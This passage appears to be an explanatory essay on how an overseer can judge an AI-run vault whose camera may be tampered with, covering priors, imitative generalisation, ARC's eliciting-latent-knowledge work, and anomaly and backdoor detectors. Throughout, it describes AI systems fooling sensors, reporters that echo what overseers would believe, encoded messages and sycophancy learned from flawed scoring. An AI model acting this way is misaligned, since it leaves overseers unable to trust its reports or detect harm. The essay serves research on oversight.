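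That pattern suggests that people still saw the targets about as well but wanted more evidence before reporting one. Psychologists separate these two factors with signal detection theory, in which *sensitivity* is how well someone can tell targets from other things and the *criterion* is how much evidence they need before saying "yes". Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion moved towards "no" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. The true shift may be smaller, because less precise studies tended to report larger shifts.

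A stricter criterion is what Bayes' rule recommends if all mistakes are equally bad. Let p be the share of images that contain a target. An observer who wants to minimise the expected cost should say "yes" when

P(image | target) / P(image | no target) > [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

If half the images contain targets and both kinds of error are equally bad, an observer should report a target whenever the image is more likely with a target than without one. If 1% contain targets, the image has to be 99 times as likely with one. But a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary second scan. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold at 1% falls from 99 to about 2. So the observers may have had a good idea of how rare the targets were and still used a criterion that did not suit the stakes. This is a reason to ask a vault owner how likely tampering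 is and to calculate the value separately, since a verdict that the picture "looks fine" combines the two.

Asking for probabilities does not remove every effect of expectations, because they also affect how hard people look. Caruso and colleagues describe a leading account of these experiments that includes a second threshold for how long someone searches before giving up. An owner who expects no tampering may stop watching before the one frame that would have revealed it.

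Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in studies where observers learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Caruso and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kunar and colleagues in which exaggerated feedback about misses reversed the effect and made people report too many cancers. Whoever controls the feedback can therefore make an evaluator more or less suspicious without changing the images.

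### Counting past cases

Measured frequencies do not depend on anyone's mood or recent experience, and other people can check them. They work well as priors for problems that happen often and are eventually discovered. An insurer with records of 10,000 vaults has a better idea of how often thieves break in than any single owner does.

To use the records, the owner has to decide which cases count as similar. Statisticians call this group a *reference class*. It could be all vaults, vaults in the same city, vaults with the same camera, or vaults run by an AI system, and each may give a different frequency. A narrow class resembles the owner's vault more closely but contains fewer cases, and there are no records for a new kind of vault. A poorly chosen class can lead to a wrong inference, as the Flickr photographs behind PULSE did with the portrait of Obama.

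The records are also incomplete for tampering, since they include only the cases that somebody discovered. Suppose the insurer's 10,000 vaults include 800 thefts in front of a working camera and 20 discovered cases of tampering. The cameras at the other 9,180 vaults show a diamond, but some of those diamonds may be gone because of undiscovered tampering. Estimating how many requires knowing what share of tampering investigators discover, and the records don't include that number.

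Counting the 20 discovered cases, 9,200 cameras showed a diamond. If investigators discover one case in ten, there were 200 cases of tampering in all, and the probability of tampering given a picture of a diamond is 200/9,200 = 0.022. The inferred value is 0.978 − 9 × 0.022 = 0.78, exactly the first owner's answer. Other discovery rates give very different answers from the same records:

| Share of tampering that investigators discover | Total cases of tampering | Probability of tampering, given a picture of a diamond | Inferred value |
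|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 0.002 | 0.98 |
| 1 in 10 | 200 | 0.022 | 0.78 |
| 1 in 46 | 920 | 0.100 | 0.00 |
| 1 in 100 | 2,000 | 0.217 | −1.17 |

Someone who takes the count of 20 at face value has assumed that the top row is correct. More records of the same kind would make the ratio of 20 to 10,000 more precise but would not help choose between the rows.

Opening a random sample of vaults that look fine would help. Another option is to copy the radiology study, which planted known cancers among the ordinary scans and counted how many the radiologists caught. The insurer could hire people to tamper with 100 cameras and count how many its investigators notice. If they notice ten, the second row is a reasonable estimate, at least for the kinds of tampering the hired people know how to do. The discovery rate could be much lower for a better thief, or for an AI system with a method nobody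 has thought of. Missed tumours are easier to count because they usually cause symptoms later, and the records can then be corrected, whereas a replica that nobody examines may never be detected.

### Giving every state the same weight

An owner who distrusts both opinions and records might give every state the same probability. This looks neutral because nobody has to defend a particular number, and two people who list the same states will assign the same probabilities. Equal probabilities are also correct for a fair die, because its six faces are physically alike and renumbering them would change nothing.

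A safe diamond and a tampered camera are not alike in that way, so the answer depends on how the owner divides up the possibilities. With two states in the preimage, each gets a probability of 0.5, and the picture's inferred value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−9) = −4. Suppose a security consultant then points out nine ways to tamper with the camera, such as looping old footage or putting a photograph in front of the lens. If the owner lists them separately, there are ten states with a probability of 0.1 each. Tampering now has a total probability of 0.9, and the value falls to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−9) = −8. Under this rule, the value keeps falling as the owner learns of more methods and lists them, even though the consultant has not said that any of the nine is common.

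The owner could just as well divide up the good outcome, say by listing nine positions in which the diamond might be lying. Tampering then gets 0.1 and the value rises to 0. In general, with m states in which the diamond is safe and n in which someone has tampered with the camera, equal weights give

V̂ = (m − 9n) / (m + n)

The owner can get as close as desired to any value between −9 and 1 by choosing m and n. To match the first owner's odds, the list would need 45 safe states for every case of tampering.

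The owner can fix this by assigning probability in stages, first giving tampering 0.5 as a whole and then splitting that among the nine methods. This keeps the value at −4 however many methods the consultant adds. But the owner still has to choose the starting groups, here "safe" and "tampered with". Someone who started with equal probabilities for "safe", "camera tampered with" and "replica on the pedestal" would give the bad outcomes a total probability of two-thirds.

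Quantities that vary continuously have the same problem. Suppose an owner knows only that break-ins at a vault happen between once a year and once a century. If the owner treats every average gap from 1 to 100 years as equally likely, the expected number of break-ins is about 0.047 a year. If the owner treats every rate from 0.01 to 1 a year as equally likely, it is about 0.51, or eleven times as high, even though both priors express ignorance about the same thing. For photographs, giving every possible combination of pixels equal weight would amount to a firm belief that the picture shows static, since almost all combinations look like static.

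Equal weights are harmless among states with the same value, because dividing the weight differently wouldn't change the result. When states differ as much as a safe diamond and a stolen one, equal weights seem to be the worst of the three options, because the inferred value depends on how someone happened to list the states. For the vault, it would be sensible to start with counts from the times someone opened it and looked, and to use a person's judgment for the share of tampering that goes undiscovered. That person would need to know a lot about how someone could tamper with the vault undetected, and the owner may not know enough when an AI system runs the vault.

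### Imitative generalisation

Paul Christiano, who helped create the SmartVault, proposed "learning the prior", which is meant to supply the missing knowledge while still relying on human judgment about what is plausible. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains a simplified version with an example about dogs.

Suppose people want a program to recognise dog breeds that they can't name themselves. They have a set D of labelled photographs, in which every husky stands on snow, and a set D′ of unlabelled photographs, in which some huskies are on grass. Two rules fit D equally well. One is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and the other is that a photograph with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. A neural network trained on D has something like a prior of its own, which comes from its design and training method, and it may well favour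 the white-pixel rule, which a person would find absurd.

The proposal is to search for a description, z, that people find plausible and that also fits the data. In the example, z is a set of written instructions for recognising each breed. The best description is the one that maximises

log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the photographs x in D and their labels y. Prior(z) is how plausible a person finds the instructions before seeing the data, and P(y | x, z) is the probability the person would give to label y for photograph x if the instructions were true.

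As a made-up example, suppose a person gives the wolf-like description a probability of 0.01 and the white-pixel rule 0.00001, and that both rules give the correct label a probability of 0.9 for each of 100 photographs. The second term is then about −10.5 for both, and the wolf-like description scores higher by log 1,000, or 6.9, entirely because of the prior. The data can still outweigh the person's prior if one rule fits them better than the other. If the wolf-like description gave the correct labels a probability of only 0.8, the white-pixel rule would gain 0.118 on it with each photograph and overtake it after 59.

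Nobody could answer all the questions that such a search would raise, so the method trains models to imitate the answers:

1. People judge how plausible various descriptions are, and how likely various labels are if a given description is true. In practice, they would compare pairs, which is easier than giving probabilities. Models learn to predict these judgments.
2. A search looks for the z with the highest total score. As it moves to new kinds of description, people judge some of those too, and the models retrain.
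3. People receive the winning description and use it to label a random sample of photographs from D′.
4. A final model learns from those labels and handles the rest of D′.

In the last stage, the model trains on the kind of photographs it will later label, including huskies on grass. People made the step from snow to grass, using instructions they found believable. A rare failure that never appeared in the sample could still go undetected.

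If z is a single hypothesis, the proposal selects the one with the highest posterior probability. Judging the vault by its most likely state would ignore the risk of tampering, but z can also describe uncertainty, for instance that tampering accounts for 2% of the pictures that show a diamond. With a suitable measure of how far z departs from the person's prior, the result matches a correct Bayesian update on all of D.

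For the vault, z might explain what the AI system's commands do to the cameras. An owner who had read z might see that one step in a long plan loops old footage, and then the video would no longer reassure them. It is doubtful whether anyone can find or understand such a z. *Imitative Generalisation* calls the idea "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", and *Notes on Learning the Prior* treats the representation of z as the central issue.

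Written text is the obvious choice, but a text containing everything a powerful model knows would be too long for anyone to read, and there is no efficient way to search long texts. Other AI systems might help by finding the relevant passages or by debating them in front of a person. Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. People can recognise dogs but mostly can't explain how, and it is much less clear how written instructions could teach someone to predict how a protein folds.

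Another option is to let z be a neural network with notes on what each part detects. The notes could be wrong. If every husky in D is on snow, a snow detector labeled "husky detector" would fit the data perfectly, and a person could rule it out only by sensing that the network's structure does not match its notes. A person can easily judge whether a paragraph about huskies is plausible, but it is hard to say what it would mean to have a prior over thousands of connected claims about the world, or over an annotated network.

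Several projects have built something like one part of imitative generalisation. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) fits a prior over hypotheses written in ordinary language to people's judgments, so nobody has to state the prior directly. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) study the search for good language model instructions. They argue that favouring natural-sounding text helps to explain why these instructions work on new cases even when little data was available. But natural-sounding text can be false, and imitative generalisation needs people to judge whether z is likely to be true.

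The closest experiment may be in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026), which compares two ways of improving a language model's score on tasks whose scoring rules have deliberate flaws. Ordinary reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, while the alternative changes only its written instructions, so whatever the system learns has to appear there. In one task, the scoring rewarded the model for agreeing with the false ideas of trusting users. The resulting instructions told the model, in plain English that a person could read and delete, to debunk a suspicion if the user checks advice with professionals and to confirm it if the user trusts advice blindly.

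In two of the three tasks, no set of written instructions scored as well as reinforcement learning, perhaps because some strategies are hard to put into words. Deleting the offending passages left a few remnants that still indirectly caused some of the bad behaviour. A reader commented that the work resembled imitative generalisation, and knew of no other experiments on the idea. The work did not test the main claim, that people who read a description found in this way would make better judgments about cases they could not otherwise understand.

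### Changing the picture to suit the viewer

Imitative generalisation tries to give people better background beliefs. Assistive state estimation, the method Reddy, Levine and Dragan describe in *Assisted Perception*, leaves people's beliefs alone and changes what they see. Some car mirrors make distant traffic look further away than it is. They carry a printed warning, but drivers must correct for the distortion themselves. An assistant that knew how a particular driver misjudges distance could show an image that the driver would read correctly.

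The assistant first forms its own belief b(s) about the state. It also has a model, b_H, of what the person would believe after seeing any given image. It then shows the image õ that minimises

D_KL( b(s) ‖ b_H(s | õ) )

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are the same. The assistant aims for a correct belief and leaves the decision to the person, so it does not need to know what the person is trying to do at that moment.

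When the assistant does not know how a person misreads images, it can learn this from the person's actions. After each practice run, it finds out the person's goal, works out a nearly ideal way to achieve it, and looks for beliefs that would make the person's actions sensible. For example, a pilot who wants to keep a spacecraft level but corrects too late probably thinks it is tilting less than it is. This method assumes that the person's mistakes come from false beliefs, but a pilot who is slow to move the controls might produce the same actions.

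Reddy and colleagues tested the method on 12 people, each of whom did four tasks:

| Task | The person's difficulty | What the assistant did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | Saw one row of pixels at a time | Showed the most informative rows first | 74.2% correct, against 71.7% with rows in random order |
| Driving a car in a video game | The video kept freezing | Showed a prediction of the current view | Stayed on the road more |
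| Finding a goal on a small map | Did not know where some objects were | Mentioned only distinctive objects that the person knew | Reached the goal sooner |
| Landing a spacecraft in a video game | Tended to land at an unsafe angle | Exaggerated the tilt indicator | Kept the craft more level |

The researchers knew the person's difficulty in advance for the first two tasks, but the assistant had to learn it for the other two. In the map task, the assistant correctly learned that people were ignoring objects whose positions they did not know. A version that did not learn this kept mentioning those objects and helped less. In the landing game, the assistant learned a different amount of exaggeration for each person.

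The improvement with the digits was small, although the method did far better than showing the rows from top to bottom. Reddy and colleagues note that they measured people's performance and could not observe their beliefs, so the altered images may have helped for some other reason. With simulated users, whose beliefs the researchers could read directly, the assistant did make those beliefs more accurate. In one simulated house, it raised the share of users who reached their goal from 73% to 100%.

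In the vault, suppose the assistant has good evidence that tampering is as likely as not, while the first owner, looking at a clear picture of a diamond, puts the odds at 45 to 1 against it. The assistant could show a picture that the owner considers 45 times as likely if someone has tampered with the camera as if no one has, perhaps one with a visible jump in the footage. The owner would then correctly consider tampering as likely as not, but on the basis of false evidence, since the jump never happened.

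An assistant that does this alters the camera's picture to control what the owner believes, as a thief does. The difference is whether the belief is true, which the owner can't check from the picture. The method therefore needs an assistant that is honest and better informed than the person. In the digit and map tasks, the assistant saw more than the person did. In the driving game, it saw the same frozen video but was better at predicting where the car had gone. If an assistant had only the vault's camera feed and understood no better than the owner how that feed could go wrong, it would only be replacing the owner's prior with its own.

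## Recovering the hidden state from a model that predicts the camera

An assistant that corrects an owner's beliefs needs more information about the vault than the owner has. The SmartVault's predictor might have that information, because it forecasts the footage that would follow from plans too complicated for a person to understand, including plans that tamper with the camera. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor in some sense has information about the tampering, since otherwise it could not forecast the footage once the camera stops showing the room. If people could extract that information, they could use it in place of their own guess about how common tampering is.

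### Scoring states by the images they lead to

Scott Viteri, who described people as picking the most likely state behind an image, also suggested a way to do better. The proposal uses a model M, which takes an action a and the current image o and predicts the next image. It also uses a function T, which moves the world forward by one step. Viteri called the procedure a recognizer:

1. Take a state s from the preimage of o and work out which image would follow if someone took action a in that state. That image is O(T(a(s))).
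2. Compare it with the model's prediction, M(a, o).
3. Repeat this for many actions and add up the results to get a score for s.
4. Score every other state in the preimage, and rescale the scores so that they sum to one.
5. Average the human judgment H over the states, using the scores as probabilities.

Trying many actions helps because states that look alike now may respond differently to the same action. Suppose a thief may have replaced the live camera feed with a loop of old footage. Switching off the lights would darken a live feed but leave the loop bright.

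Viteri's first formula compared the two images using L₂, the ordinary Euclidean distance between them. This distance is larger when the images differ more, so the formula as written favours the states that fit worst. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and M predicts a picture of brightness 1 after the lights go off. The safe vault would give a brightness of 0, which is a distance of 1 from the prediction, and the loop would give a brightness of 1, which is a distance of 0. After rescaling, the safe vault gets all the probability, although the prediction fits only the loop.

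Viteri agreed that the formula needed a measure of similarity and proposed the inner product, which multiplies two images pixel by pixel and adds up the results. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. In the example, the loop now gets a probability of 0.73, which at least correctly makes it the more likely state. But if M predicts darkness, every inner product is zero, so the two states get 0.5 each even though only the safe vault fits that prediction.

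The formula needs a score that is highest when the two images are the same, and it needs a prior:

weight of s = P(s | o) × exp( −Σ ‖M(a, o) − O(T(a(s)))‖² / 2σ² )

The sum runs over the actions, and σ is the typical prediction error. With σ = 0.25 and the first owner's prior, a prediction of a bright picture raises the probability of tampering from 0.022 to 0.985 and lowers the inferred value from 0.78 to −8.85. A prediction of darkness lowers the probability of tampering almost to zero. Without P(s | o), the recognizer would give equal weight to all states that lead to the same images under every action, so the answer would depend on how someone had listed the states.

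Even the repaired formula works only if M has information that the owner lacks. Viteri's M receives an action and the current image, which is the same whether or not the footage is on a loop, so M must make the same prediction in both cases. That prediction could reflect how often such images came from looped footage in the training data, but that would only be another prior. ARC's predictor is better able to distinguish the two cases because it also receives the earlier footage and the plan the system is about to carry out.

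Christiano replied that ARC wanted to do this, and that intuitively it should be possible to recover hidden information this way, but that it was not clear how. One obstacle is that step 1 requires a full description of each possible state of the real world and the exact rules for how the world changes, which nobody has. People have a simplified model of the world with its own states, and Christiano said that all of ARC's strategies involve that model.

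Viteri then drafted a version that translates the machine's internal state into a human one. It maps the machine's state to camera images, then the images to real states that could have produced them, and then those states to what a person would conclude. Christiano asked how anyone would get access to the true camera function, and which prior would be used to invert it. The first step also seems to lose the information that matters. If two machine states lead to the same images, but the diamond is present in one and gone in the other, both are translated into the same human state, and the owner can again judge only the images.

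### Two reporters that give the same answers in training

Christiano and colleagues at ARC start by imagining a second output for the predictor, the *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on cases they fully understand, such as a vault run by a weak AI system, and hope it also answers correctly in harder cases. ARC calls the general task eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

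This training could produce two different reporters. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each position in space, for example, the translator finds the position that contains the diamond and reports whether it is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The *human simulator* takes only the video and the list of actions from the predictor, works out what a person would conclude from them, and reports that conclusion.

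| Situation | Diamond | What people would believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | Present | Present | "Present" | "Present" |
| Theft in full view of the camera | Gone | Gone | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| Clumsy tampering that anyone would notice | Gone | Gone | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| Tampering that nobody can detect | Gone | Present | "Gone" | "Present" |

The training data can include only the first three rows, because people would give the wrong answer in the fourth. Both reporters answer those three correctly, so they have the same training loss, and more examples of the same three kinds will not distinguish them. If people mislabel one case in 100 in a predictable way, the human simulator matches all 100 labels and the direct translator only 99, so training favours the simulator.

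Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into theorems. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the system considers most probable. They consider systems that act optimally however their circumstances change. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that such a system can learn to predict, every such system copies them and is dishonest. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that says what the evaluator would believe. In one of their examples, a model learns to judge code from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the model could be predicting either which code is correct or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ when the code contains bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

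The second theorem shows that an honest system is not guaranteed, but it doesn't establish how likely a dishonest one is. It also assumes that training doesn't favour any system over others that perform equally well. Real training does, and it may favour simpler or faster networks. Whether this helps depends on whether translating is simpler than simulating a person, and Christiano and colleagues could imagine cases where it is not. Friedl and colleagues suggest using feedback about what happens inside the system as well as about its answers.

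### Measuring the distance between machine states and human states

David Dalrymple, a researcher who joined the discussion of Viteri's proposal, suggested a way to match the machine's states with human ones without describing the real world at all. The machine's model and the human's model have different internal states, but both predict the same kind of images and accept the same actions. One can therefore compare a human state h with a machine state m by what they predict:

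d(h, m) = max over actions a of [ D(a) + γ × expected d(h′, m′) ]

D(a) is how much the two predictions differ after action a, h′ and m′ are the states that follow, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later differences count for less. With γ = 0.9, a difference 20 steps ahead counts about 12% as much as an immediate one. Taking the maximum is like letting an opponent look for the experiment that best separates the two states. Dalrymple's first version didn't discount later differences, which made it too strict. If the machine understood the world better than people do, the opponent could always find some sequence of actions whose result the machine expected and people thought nearly impossible.

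The value of a machine state is then a weighted average of the values of human states. Each human state has weight exp(−βd), where d is its distance from the machine state, so nearby states count most. A machine state far from every human state gets a warning or a penalty. Suppose β = 2 and a machine state is at distance 0 from "diamond safe", which has value 1, and at distance 3 from "visible tampering", which has value 0. The weights are 1 and about 0.0025, so the machine state's value is about 0.998.

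Christiano objected with a counterexample in which someone disconnects the camera and the vault's controls from the world and plugs them into a box. The box runs a simulation of the human's own model, starting from "diamond safe", and sends the simulated images to the camera. Every action then has exactly the result that people expect from a safe vault. The distance to "diamond safe" is zero, so this state also gets 0.98, even though the diamond may be anywhere.

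Dalrymple accepted this but questioned how serious it was. If the machine makes identical predictions from the two states, from that point on it behaves exactly like a machine that believes the diamond is safe, so perhaps there is no knowledge left to extract. Christiano answered that the machine does know about the box, because it predicted what would happen by reasoning about how to build the box.

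Dalrymple also thought that the machine would have no reason to look for such a state, because the box and a safe vault earn the same reward and the box is much harder to set up. Christiano replied that this depends on the task. As people set harder tasks, or as burglars become more capable, the honest solution gets harder, while fooling the sensors stays about as hard as before. Dalrymple conceded the point for tasks where the good outcome is hard to reach, which made a vault that already holds its diamond a misleading example.

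Dalrymple also argued that a real box would be imperfect. Something outside could break it and reveal the empty pedestal, so a good predictor would expect surprises that a safe vault does not produce. Christiano agreed that tampering that never gives any sign is unrealistic, and that realistic tampering should be much easier to catch. But ARC wanted a method that would work even in the worst case.

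They finally discussed the steps that lead up to the box. Because a half-built box is easy to sabotage, Dalrymple hoped that at some point a short sequence of actions would make the camera show something impossible, which would put that earlier state far from any human state. Christiano doubted that this would always happen. A machine could first install a filter that blocks any action outside a plan it has already committed to, and then nobody could divert the plan halfway. Christiano also worried that every machine state might be a few actions away from something people consider impossible, in which case the method would flag everything.

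The box is hard to deal with because the distance depends only on predicted images, which are the same for the box and the safe vault. Looking at earlier states helps only if some of them produce different images. The Alignment Research Center listed the box in *Prizes for ELK proposals* among the difficulties that a solution must overcome, and retroactively awarded Dalrymple $5,000.

### States with no human counterpart

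Both Viteri and Dalrymple needed to match the machine's states with human ones. A year earlier, in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth had asked what such a match would mean. He starts from the fact that people care about things they cannot see. They want strangers to be happy, not just to look happy. Their values therefore depend on *latent variables*, which are part of a person's model of the world but can't be observed directly. Whether the diamond is safe is a latent variable in the owner's model.

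An AI system that learns from people's judgments of pictures can easily miss this. Wentworth imagines one that shows people pictures from different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. Some of the worlds contain a genocide, but people notice it only if the pictures include news photographs of mass graves. The system may infer that people prefer genocides that the news doesn't report.

To remedy this, the system could pursue what people value in reality rather than their estimates of it, but this requires their latent variables to correspond to something real, and some don't. A person may care about the happiness of ghosts, but no fact about the world determines whether ghosts are happy. By contrast, examining one tree helps to predict what others are like, so even a mind with a very different picture of the world would probably notice the pattern. The pointers problem is to determine which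 things in the world, if any, a person's latent variables refer to.

An AI system that uses the person's model of the world will make that model's mistakes, but a better model may not contain the quantities that the person cares about. Abram Demski, who had earlier written about "pointers" to values, followed up in January 2021 with *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, which separates Wentworth's question from related problems such as AI systems that manipulate the people they serve.

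Part of the difficulty has an older name, *ontological crisis*. An ontology is the set of things that a model of the world contains. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent that defines its goals in terms of one model's states and then adopts a better model. The agent must translate its goals or lose them, and de Blanc looks for a translation under which the two models behave as similarly as possible. Christiano pointed out that Viteri's setup was very similar to de Blanc's.

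The translation can be hard even for a diamond, which a model that records every atom would still represent as a region of carbon atoms in a crystal. Suppose a thief takes the diamond from the vault and leaves a copy that is identical down to the position of each atom. An owner who wanted that particular diamond, perhaps because it belonged to a grandparent, would say it was gone, while one who wanted something to sell might not care. To translate correctly, the reporter would need to know whether the owner meant that particular diamond or any identical one, and the owner may never have thought about it.

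The Alignment Research Center assumes a milder version of the problem, in which a correct translation exists but is very complicated, and people could understand the relevant facts with enough time or help. Friedl and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that the system and its developers use the same variables. They ask what an honest answer would be if the system's model contained nothing that matched the question.

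### The 2022 prizes

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for training methods that would produce the direct translator. A method could win without solving the whole problem, as long as it survived every counterexample ARC had already published. ARC's *ELK prize results* (2022) reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000 in awards. ARC found a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals.

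One family of proposals starts from two situations that produce the same video. If the diamond is safe in one and gone in the other, the human simulator gives the same answer for both because it looks only at the video, while the direct translator gives different answers. This suggests rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. But a reporter could also earn that reward by using the internal state as a source of randomness to pick among the situations that a person would think fit the video. With the first owner's beliefs, it would report tampering for about 2% of the videos that show a diamond, regardless of whether tampering had occurred in them.

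Another family of proposals would penalise a reporter whose answer jumps between cases where the predictor's internal states are close together. Suppose a robber raises a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the diamond. People can see the screen go up if it takes a second, but at some speed it goes up entirely between two frames. The human simulator's answer then jumps from "gone" to "present", although the robbery has hardly changed. However, the predictor might store its beliefs as something like sentences, where inserting the word "not" is a tiny change that completely alters the meaning, and then an honest reporter's answer would jump too.

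| Proposal | Why it might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that help another AI system | True statements about the world are useful | The reporter hides a code in its wording, or in its answers to questions that people can't check |
| Let the reporter use only a few of the predictor's internal values | The facts come earlier in the calculation than the images | Predicting what a person will believe may need even fewer values |
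| Train reporters for a series of slightly better predictors | Each honest reporter needs only a small update | A predictor may start to use an entirely new way of modelling the world |
| Let the predictor hand some of its work to a model of human reasoning | Only honest descriptions would get useful work back | The predictor describes an imaginary computer and has the human model work out what it does |

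Many of the counterexamples assume that simulating a person is much simpler than translating honestly, which nobody has shown for real systems. ARC also awarded prizes to proposals that forced it to make some of its assumptions more pessimistic. The contest therefore left open whether a simple method would work in practice, but ARC could imagine a way for every proposed method to fail.

### Checking whether a picture has its normal cause

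The Alignment Research Center (ARC) next tried to avoid translation. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposes collecting many cases where the camera shows a diamond and the diamond is definitely there. Researchers would then explain, in terms of the predictor's internal workings, why it predicts a picture of a diamond in these cases. In a new case, they would check whether the same explanation applies. If the prediction has a different explanation, they would treat the case as suspicious, without needing to understand that explanation.

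Even a perfect copy of the diamond should fail the check. Normally the picture stays the same because the atoms hold their positions against small disturbances. With a copy, it stays the same because someone carefully put everything back after a huge disturbance. Let f(x) be some property of the predictor's output, such as the probability it assigns to a diamond appearing. For a new case x*, the method measures how much of the difference between f(x*) and the usual average of f comes from the factors that explain f's ordinary variation.

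The method needs a definition of "explanation", which ARC did not have. It also has trouble with harmless surprises. David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, imagined a thief who sends a swarm of tiny robots, which the vault's AI system shoots down with its own swarm. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that did not appear in the original cases. Matolcsi suspected that even an unfamiliar drill might set off false alarms.

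ARC's answer was to look for the inconsistencies that half-finished tampering produces. Removing half the steps from an honest plan may leave the cameras showing an empty pedestal, but they will agree with one another. Removing half the steps from a plan to fake three camera feeds may leave one camera showing a diamond while another shows none. Matolcsi thought this clever but pointed out several gaps. If the AI system hired people to do the tampering, leaving out some of its own steps might stop the whole plan instead of half of it. If a thief attacked the cameras while the AI system defended them, removing half of the honest defence would produce the same disagreement between cameras.

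Michael Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists the idea as an optional part of ARC's programme and says it is now "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has yet stated the idea as a precise mathematical conjecture. ARC now concentrates on estimating how a network behaves from its weights, without running it on examples. The aim is to estimate how often the network would do something disastrous, even if nobody has ever seen it happen. For one simple type of network with random weights, ARC can estimate the average output more efficiently than by sampling. Trained networks are harder because the estimates have to account for the structure that training creates.

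Christiano has returned to lead ARC. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He still believes that explanations of a network could be used to define goals in terms of what causes an observation, as the vault's owner needs. ARC has not spent much time on this recently, because finding the explanations is probably the bigger obstacle.

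### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

Other researchers have tested anomaly detectors without first developing a theory of explanation. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two language models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned someone like "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned someone like "Bob". The detectors were trained on the models' internal activity on easy Alice questions, then tested on whether they could detect when the models used Bob's rule on harder questions with new names.

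The researchers measured how often a detector scored a randomly chosen Bob question higher than a randomly chosen Alice question, where guessing would score 0.5. The best detector averaged 0.94 on one model and 0.79 on the other. On the second model, scores on everything except arithmetic were below 0.8, and many were close to 0.5. Detectors did better in an earlier version of the test with only two names, apparently in part because they recognised the names. A vault owner could similarly overestimate a detector that had learned to recognise some incidental feature of the tampering in its test cases.

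In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how much each change affects its performance on a new input and on a set of trusted inputs. They do this instead of examining internal activity, which an attacker can disguise. If the model handles all the inputs in the same way, the same changes should improve or worsen its performance on all of them. A weak correlation between the effects on the new input and on the trusted ones suggests that the model uses a different mechanism for the new input.

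They tested this on *backdoors*, hidden responses that an attacker trains into a model and can set off with a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. Across seven kinds of attack and four image collections, the method averaged 0.93 on a standard score for such defences, compared with 0.83 for the next best. It also worked on language models whose makers had disguised the models' internal activity. This is good evidence that one can sometimes detect an unusual mechanism without understanding it. Backdoors are easier to detect than a tampered camera, though, because the attacker adds them to a model that otherwise works normally, while a predictor might use much the same mechanism to forecast real and faked footage.

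*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) addresses the reporter's side of the problem. It describes a method that tells a language model during training how good its evaluator is. The model is meant to learn how answers should change as evaluators improve, so that people can later ask it to answer as if the evaluator were ideal. The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar idea among the prize entries and objected that the model might just learn what each evaluator in the training data would say. Nothing would then determine its answers for an evaluator better than any it had seen.

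One can also check whether a system's actions reveal knowledge that its answers leave out. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) asks a language model for a probability, records what the model then does, and compares both with the truth. If the stated probability were everything the model believed, its actions would not help predict the truth better. Suppose the vault's AI system reports a 2% chance of tampering for each of 1,000 pictures, and tampering occurred in 20 of them. Its reports look accurate, but it also moved the guards away from the door in 18 of those 20 cases and in only 10 of the other 980. When the guards have moved, the chance of tampering is 18 in 28, or 64%, so the system must have had information that its reports did not contain.

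*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports a related measure, which compares a model's responses with one another rather than with the truth. It infers the model's underlying belief from many of its responses, uses that belief to predict other responses, and checks how much of the predictive power remains when a single stated probability is used instead. Over 90% remains for the best models, and considerably less for weak ones. A capable model's stated probability therefore seems to be a good summary of the belief behind its other responses. If the model also knows more about tampering than people do, asking it may give the owner a better prior than any person could supply. But consistent responses can still be wrong, and a system that always responded as if it shared its evaluators' beliefs could score well on this measure. Comparing a system's reports and actions with the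 truth is a stronger check, but nobody could run it on tampering that people never discover.

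## Computing the value and testing how far it moves

Whether the probability of tampering comes from a person, an insurer's records or an AI system, the owner needs a rule that uses it to combine the states in the preimage into a verdict on the picture. The owner should also check how much the verdict would change if the probability were wrong, because more pictures of the same kind will not correct the probability.

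### The most likely state, the average and the worst state

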